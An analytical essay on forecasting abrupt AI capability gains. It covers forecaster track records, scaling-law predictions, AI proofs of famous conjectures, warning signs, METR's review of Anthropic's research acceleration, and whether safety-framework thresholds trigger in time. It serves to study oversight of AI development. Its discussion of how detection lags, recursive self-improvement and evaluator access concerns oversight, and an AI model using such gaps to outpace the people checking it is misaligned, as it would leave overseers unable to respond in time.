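Kott and Perconti's own results were much more encouraging. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them. The average accuracy was 76%. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, scored 87%, while those about physical things like guns and vehicles scored 65%. They cite a similar pattern in forecasts from 1967, when trends in computing were already steady enough to extrapolate.

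The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from how the predictions were scored. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if the technology existed anywhere by 2020, however early it had arrived, and gave partial credit. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, which is what this scoring tests. The study also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, so it measures the share of warnings that were correct, not the hit rate. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation, and it matters even more for anyone worried about sudden jumps.

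### Forecasts of AI scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to come due. It gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI:

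| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in all four rows. These errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because a forecaster who underestimates language models in general will get every row wrong.

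The participants expected too much progress on climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times the true figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey in June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It covers more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In April and May 2026, respondents forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

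The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. More than seven months remained, so the forecasts were almost certainly too low. But the result also suggests that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than it seemed on Anthropic's own index. Benjamin Todd had used that index to predict a result of about six hours.

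The panel has raised its forecasts of AI's impact after earlier underestimates. In 2025 and again in 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved further because they had expected less and had more to correct.

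People do better when they forecast scores on existing tests a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in one survey with the results:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. Their two clearest errors were both underestimates. The larger one was on hacking, and it could have served as an early sign of the alarm that Mythos Preview caused in that area a few months later.

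Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks too low, since GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, close to her 80th percentile. Her forecast has still been slightly more accurate than the extrapolated trend.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the hardest test because the outcomes were famous and abrupt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove this statement, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had checked the proof with several programs by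 the next day.

About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is extremely hard for any computer. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast specifically about this conjecture, but there were several about the Riemann hypothesis.

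In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, was that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Only 21 people had answered. A larger group of 61 people forecast when someone would next solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of very hard problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The median date was September 2031, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI solved another problem in the set, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. That was five years before the median date and about two years before the early end of the range.

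On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 86% for no proof in October 2025. Traders thought that if a proof came, it would most likely be a collaboration between people and AI, as it was, but they put the chance of that at only 8%. In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. This was technically right, since the proof came from Anthropic, but it hardly suggests that traders expected a proof.

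The institute's panel had considered a similar question in 2025. Its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher.

The best forecast came from a broader question. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 29% chance that AI would prove at least one before 2027. If the 129 conjectures were equally difficult and independent, 29% would correspond to a chance of only about 0.27% for each:

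$$1 - (1 - 0.0027)^{129} \approx 0.29$$

A trader could therefore take the broad question seriously and still give the Riemann hypothesis almost no chance of being solved. But the conjectures' chances weren't independent, because a model that can solve one famous problem can probably solve others. This is why the solutions came in a cluster. The 29% would have been better read as the chance that AI would become good enough at research mathematics, in which case several conjectures might be solved within months.

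A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, half a year later than the median the previous November. With 17 forecasters, that shift probably means little, but they hadn't become more optimistic. Neither of the autumn's proofs would automatically have met these conditions, so the date isn't comparable with the others.

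In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the math Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that this shocked mathematicians, though it didn't necessarily mean that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. Some mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable started experimenting with them and found that the models could help prove new results. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by July 2026, several systems had perfect scores at that year's Olympiad.

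The most specific warning came late. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, whose implications one mathematician called "staggering". Anthropic had also reported that an unreleased version of Claude found a new partial result after a staff member with no mathematical training told it to attempt the full problem. Someone who followed this work closely would have known about a month ahead that the full proof might be near. As with the supposed temperature limit for superconductors, the useful sign was an obscure result showing that an old barrier was weaker than people thought.

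It's hard to say whether the proofs were a jump in capability, because there was no earlier trend in the number of famous conjectures AI had proved. Scores on FrontierMath had risen steeply through the summer, but even a perfect forecast of them would not have shown how difficult the Riemann hypothesis was. A proof is also all or nothing, like the strictly marked tests in the dispute over emergent abilities, so steady progress may not be visible until a model succeeds.

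### Predicting abilities from smaller models

AI laboratories can make forecasts of a kind that outsiders usually can't. Before an expensive training run, their researchers train a series of much smaller models in the same way and fit a curve to the results. For a language model, they usually start with its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

$C$ is the amount of computing power used in training, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. The researchers estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the small models. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11% of the loss above $c$. The loss above $c$ is easy to extrapolate because it falls in a straight line on logarithmic axes.

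The best-known success is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. They also predicted its success on a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They recorded this second forecast before GPT-4 had finished training, and so before anyone could use it.

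Researchers who can predict a model's loss need a second step to predict its abilities. In 2024, Meta's researchers first predicted how much probability Llama 3 would give to the correct answers on a multiple-choice science test, then used results from existing models to convert this into a score. Although they extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, they underestimated the final score only slightly.

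These forecasts are more accurate for average scores than for individual tasks. In a 2024 paper, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated performance over a tenfold increase in computing power. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in BIG-Bench, the larger collection they came from.

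Averaging hides errors because a task that goes better than expected cancels out one that goes worse. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce a typical error of 18 points per task to about 4 points overall. A laboratory could therefore forecast the overall score well and still be badly wrong about a task that matters for safety, such as finding flaws in software.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes results on a task called "hindsight neglect", in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so the obvious forecast was that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did far better than any of them.

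The method also works only if small models occasionally succeed. OpenAI's researchers left the 15 hardest programming problems out of their forecast, which was reasonable because small models almost never solved them. But the abilities people most want warning of are often just as rare in small models. Every model before November 2026 had scored zero on the Riemann hypothesis, and no curve fitted to those zeros could have predicted when a model would succeed.

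A curve fitted to small models also may not apply if the laboratory trains a large model by a different method, as happened with reasoning models. The laboratory could fit new curves once it had small reasoning models, but by then its researchers would already know about the change.

### Did people miss jumps or disbelieve the trend?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

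This comparison covered all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI test scores. Extrapolating the trend is therefore the relevant baseline for AI, but the published summary doesn't show how well it did on the AI questions alone.

In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for the next eight months matched METR's original trend and left out the acceleration since 2023. The time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours in late April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours. The horizon would reach exactly that length if it doubled every seven months, as METR's original trend did at a 50% success rate. If it doubled every 129 days, as METR had measured since 2023, it would reach 5.9 hours.

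Over a longer period, the forecasters expected progress to be slower than even the old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. A doubling every seven months gives September 2027, but the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. A forecaster could do better than this without predicting a jump, just by assuming that progress continues at its earlier rate for another year and a half. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, though.

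However, disbelief can't explain all of the surprise at the gold medals. Part of it probably came from the break in the trend when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's index, the old trend for models without reasoning would have reached about 138 by the Olympiad in July 2025, but the best models were at about 148. Even a forecaster who trusted the old trend would have been 10 points too low, or about 20 months behind at the old rate.

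Forecasters have also let recent releases sway them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* describes a similar, wider change of mood after GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate. The two forecasters had other evidence to consider, but someone who only extended that trend would have had less reason to move their dates later and then earlier.

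The mathematics forecasts may also have failed because forecasters assumed that major results would require AGI. AGI Friday admits assuming that an AI able to settle a question that mathematicians had worked on for 80 years "would obviously have to be AGI", and others probably reasoned the same way. The panel's median expert doesn't expect AGI until 2050, if it comes this century, so anyone who thought that the Riemann hypothesis required it would naturally have given a date like 2059. But AI became extremely good at mathematics while it was still unreliable at much ordinary office work. If forecasters did tie this specific ability to a general one, a better estimate of the overall trend would not have corrected their mistake.

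## What could a warning system for AI borrow from business practice?

None of the business tools in this table has a good record of predicting when an abrupt change will come, but some track things that a team watching AI would want to know about.

| Tool | What it tracks | What its record shows | AI jump it could warn of | How it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption S-curve | Share of eventual users | The predicted peak depends on a number that is hard to estimate early | None, though it could help with planning afterwards | The laboratory makes the jump before anyone outside uses the model |
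| Performance S-curve | Performance of one technology | Less accurate than a forecast of no change on 25 technologies | None, because it can only forecast a slowdown | The next model passes the supposed ceiling |
| Step And Wait | Size and timing of past improvements | Low typical error, but very large misses on LEDs and laser printers | Another step in a field that takes them often | The first big step comes after a long quiet period |
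| Trend with an error range | Past rate and volatility | Errors were about as large as predicted | None in advance, but it shows when a result is off the trend | One result can't distinguish a jump from a faster trend |
| Disruption theory | Cheap or inferior products | Seven of 77 famous examples fit the theory | A weak system improving quickly towards a useful level | The new model is better from the start |
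| Hype cycle | Excitement and adoption | Few technologies followed the whole curve | None | Readers mistake falling excitement for slowing progress |
| Technology radar | Tools that practitioners have come across | Nobody seems to have scored it | A capability already in use but not widely noticed | The panel has never seen the laboratory's unreleased model |
| Scenario planning | Several possible futures | Shell foresaw the direction of the 1973 oil shock, but not its size | Any that the planners imagine, without a date | A vivid story seems too likely, or nobody acts on it |

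### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a team tries to predict which new AI models will be far above trend. It catches 80% of the jumps and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other models. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a team's performance. In AI Impacts' historical data, about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. The table compares that base rate with an assumed 20% chance of a smaller jump, for 1,000 models:

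| | Large jumps (1.4%) | Smaller jumps (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 14 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 11 | 160 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 10% | 67% |
| Chance of a jump when there is no alarm | 0.3% | 5% |

The team is equally skilled in both columns. An alarm multiplies the odds of a jump by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 70 become about 1 to 9, and odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1. For half of its alarms about large jumps to be right, the team would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.1%.

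This is a reason to watch for jumps smaller than AI Impacts' "large" ones, which are far too big to be a useful target for AI. But very small jumps are hard to tell from noise. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of about five months was still just inside the range that Epoch AI expected, so about six months is the smallest jump that a single score on that index could reveal. A jump of that size still matters to a laboratory that planned to finish a safeguard six months before it expected to need it.

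The share of alarms that are right also limits how drastic a response should be. If 10% are right, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when an alarm is right is at least about ten times the loss it causes. At 67%, the harm prevented needs to be only one and a half times the loss. A long delay to a release would therefore need better evidence than a single alarm about a very large jump.

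A second sign could provide some of that evidence. If two equally good signs were independent and both gave an alarm, the chance of a large jump would rise from 10% to 48%. But requiring both alarms would reduce the hit rate to 64%. AI measures often share benchmarks, so agreement between two of them is usually weaker evidence than this.

### Which signs come early?

A warning system could start by tracking computing power and spending, because companies commit to them well before they train a model. These measures would help most when a model is far larger than any before it, as the *Great Eastern* was among ships. Even then, outsiders may have to guess a model's size from its price, as Todd did with Claude Mythos Preview.

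Todd also watches the rental price of computing power. If AI does more valuable work on each chip, companies should be willing to pay more to rent it. The price had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% over four months. The increase could reflect better models, but Todd wasn't sure whether it was the start of a trend or a blip caused by popular coding products.

Tracking spending would have given little warning of the latest acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

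Another approach is to measure an ability that a system still lacks, such as the range of aeroplanes before the first transatlantic flight. For AI, testers could record how reliably a model completes each step of a dangerous task. At 80% reliability per step, a ten-step cyberattack rarely works. To work half the time, it needs about 93%:

$$0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$$

The odds of success on each step therefore have to rise from 4 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If they had been doubling every four months, the testers would have roughly seven months' warning. However, the testers would need to know which steps matter, and their test would need enough hard tasks to measure further improvement. As Cotra explains, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the limit of what METR's test could measure. This is why METR's confidence interval for the model was so wide, and it means a large improvement could have gone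 unnoticed.

A third sign is a stronger model that a laboratory already uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes that reading much harder to believe. This sign can warn governments and rivals, but not the laboratory, which already has the capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some unreleased models and discusses how the company reviews models before its staff use them.

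The fourth sign is the automation of AI research, which could make progress itself speed up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking it with metrics such as how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how much of the research budget goes on computing power and other capital instead of staff. No single metric is enough. For example, the paper describes it as especially concerning if a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research.

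Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped.

At Anthropic, the typical self-reported gain was twofold with Opus 4.6 in February and fourfold with Mythos Preview, and by November staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. The sixfold rise would be meaningful if staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, but the surveys were informal and may have covered different people, so the exaggeration could easily have changed.

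### What METR found at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but thought that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The staff survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before it could replace researchers. METR asked for evidence that would show a change earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that much of the existing evidence was not public.

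From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

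| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or rival companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All four estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to other work.

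In April, Anthropic's trend line from Opus 4.5 onwards implied a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but the estimate depended heavily on Mythos Preview. METR reached nearly the same number half a year later, with more models and much better access. If the faster rate was real all along, Anthropic made about a year's worth of progress at the old rate in the half year before METR confirmed it.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Its researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

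Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so better access made its estimate much better informed but still left it very uncertain.

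#### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, and growth in computing power did not speed up. If $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the old growth rates of the two, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

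$$k = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

for total growth to double. If algorithms used to contribute as much as computing power, $k$ is 3. If they contributed twice as much, it is 2.5.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so doubling labour alone multiplies algorithmic progress by only $\sqrt{2}$. After allowing for uncertainty in $k$, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which would require a labour boost of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the required boost to about ten times.

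This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because the model is very sensitive to the weight given to labour. With $k = 3$, the required boost is ninefold if labour has a weight of 0.5, about fivefold if the weight is 0.7, and almost fortyfold if it is 0.3.

If better models keep making researchers faster, each improvement could speed up the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But even specialists had not agreed on the early steps. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

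### Practices that don't need an accurate forecast

People who disagree about when something will happen can sometimes agree on what to do about it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both agree that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan.

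Signposts are observations, chosen in advance, that would show which future is arriving. Todd listed five in the spring, after the announcement of Mythos Preview:

- Does it reach a six-hour time horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks?
- Are the next one or two major models above trend on the ECI?
- Does Anthropic's revenue keep growing about tenfold a year?
- Do better estimates appear of how much AI helps researchers?
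- Does computing power keep getting more expensive?

The first two signposts soon gave evidence against an acceleration. Mythos Preview's time horizon was about three hours, and the next models were close to Epoch's trend. Yet METR later found that Anthropic had probably been improving at about twice its old rate throughout this period. The fourth signpost was the valuable one, but checking it required access to the company. For each signpost, it would help to write down how likely the result would be with and without an acceleration, because a result that is nearly as likely either way should not change anyone's mind much.

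Agreeing on responses beforehand saves time after a surprise, as Shell's earlier study of a deep recession did in 2008. A laboratory could match its responses to the strength of the evidence. It could repeat the tests after one off-trend score, limit which staff may use the model after a second independent sign, and delay a release if outside testers then confirmed the result. The plan should say who has the authority to take each step and when to lift the restrictions. Without a clear end to restrictions, people will be reluctant to raise an alarm that might be false.

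Regular scanning means looking for changes on a fixed schedule, as Thoughtworks does when it updates its radar about twice a year. That may be too slow for AI. At 14 points a year on the ECI, the best models gain 7 points between updates, and they would gain 14 if progress were twice as fast. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, instead tied the testing schedule to progress. The company aimed to test its models every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

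The best-known evidence that scanning benefits companies is a 2018 study by René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum. They estimated how much foresight each large company in their sample needed, based on how complex and changeable its business environment was, and compared this with its actual practices in 2008. In 2015, companies whose foresight had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than average, and their market value had grown by 200% more.

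The seven-year gap is an advantage over surveys that measure foresight and success at the same time, because success in 2015 can't have paid for the foresight programmes of 2008. But the study didn't assign those programmes at random, and well-run companies may have been better at both foresight and making money. The period also began with a financial crisis, so companies that happened to be in resilient industries may have looked well prepared. Most importantly for AI, profit doesn't show whether a company noticed an abrupt change sooner, how many false alarms it had, or which practice helped. The study makes regular scanning look worth trying, but the 33% shouldn't be read as the effect of scanning.

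### Do capability thresholds leave enough time?

AI laboratories already have something like signposts with responses attached. Their safety frameworks name capabilities that should lead to stronger precautions. Anthropic's version is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current edition took effect on 8 July 2026.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic can declare the threshold met when it observes *or expects* such a doubling. Counting expected doublings is sensible because faster progress shows up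 in benchmark scores only after researchers have done the work.

In practice, it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards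 thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale changed quickly in the autumn. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If METR's earliest plausible date is right, the announcement came almost four months late, which at twice the old pace is enough time for nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

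No measurement is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, which is part of the difficulty. If we treat METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough range of probabilities, there was about a 40% chance that the true speed-up on Anthropic's index was above 2. The company could have agreed to start its less demanding precautions once that chance reached 25%, for instance, and to hold the more demanding ones until the evidence was stronger.

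The planned responses are also only partly ready. Anthropic intends to record important AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). But after declaring the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications". A threshold gives much less protection if the company starts deciding on its response after crossing it. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

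OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar timing problem. In the April 2025 version, one sign of the highest level of AI self-improvement was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that pace had to last three months to count, AI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm the sign. The framework also listed an earlier sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists, and a lower level, "High", which GPT-6.2 Astra has reached.

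A simple calculation shows how early a trigger needs to be. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a known score on the ECI. The trigger should be below that score by at least

$$B = g(d + r) + J$$

where $g$ is the yearly gain, $d$ the time needed to notice that a model has passed the trigger, $r$ the time needed to prepare safeguards, and $J$ the largest jump worth planning for. If noticing takes three months, safeguards take six and the largest jump is 6 points, a trend of 14 points a year requires a margin of 16.5 points. At 28 points a year, the margin is 27. Nobody knows the dangerous score precisely, so a real margin should be wider. A laboratory that keeps its old trigger while progress speeds up therefore loses warning time even if its tests work perfectly.

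### Does AI differ too much from ordinary markets?

A critic could accept all of this and still doubt that corporate practice has much to offer. A phone maker can buy a rival's product, watch thousands of customers and learn from many previous launches. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so there are few cases for estimating a base rate, and much of the important evidence is secret. AI may also speed up its own development, which phones and disk drives cannot do. That would make past trends less reliable and leave less time between a warning and the jump in capability.

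These differences are serious enough to rule out simply copying a company's radar or S-curve, but they also strengthen the case for giving outsiders better access to data. Because there are only a few developers, a small team of inspectors could cover most of the relevant work, which would be impossible in a market with thousands of firms. Secrecy made public signposts misleading in 2026, and the people with access to unreleased models had a clearer view. If AI progress can speed itself up, waiting for published scores would do more harm than it would for an ordinary product.

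However, evaluators need to keep their access even when they disagree with the company. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities partway through METR's visit. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, even if it doesn't do so.

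Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Companies could then share sensitive data without giving it to competitors. But totals alone could hide the most important change. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times for Anthropic but only 1.4 times with all developers included, so a regulator would need to see each company's figures separately.
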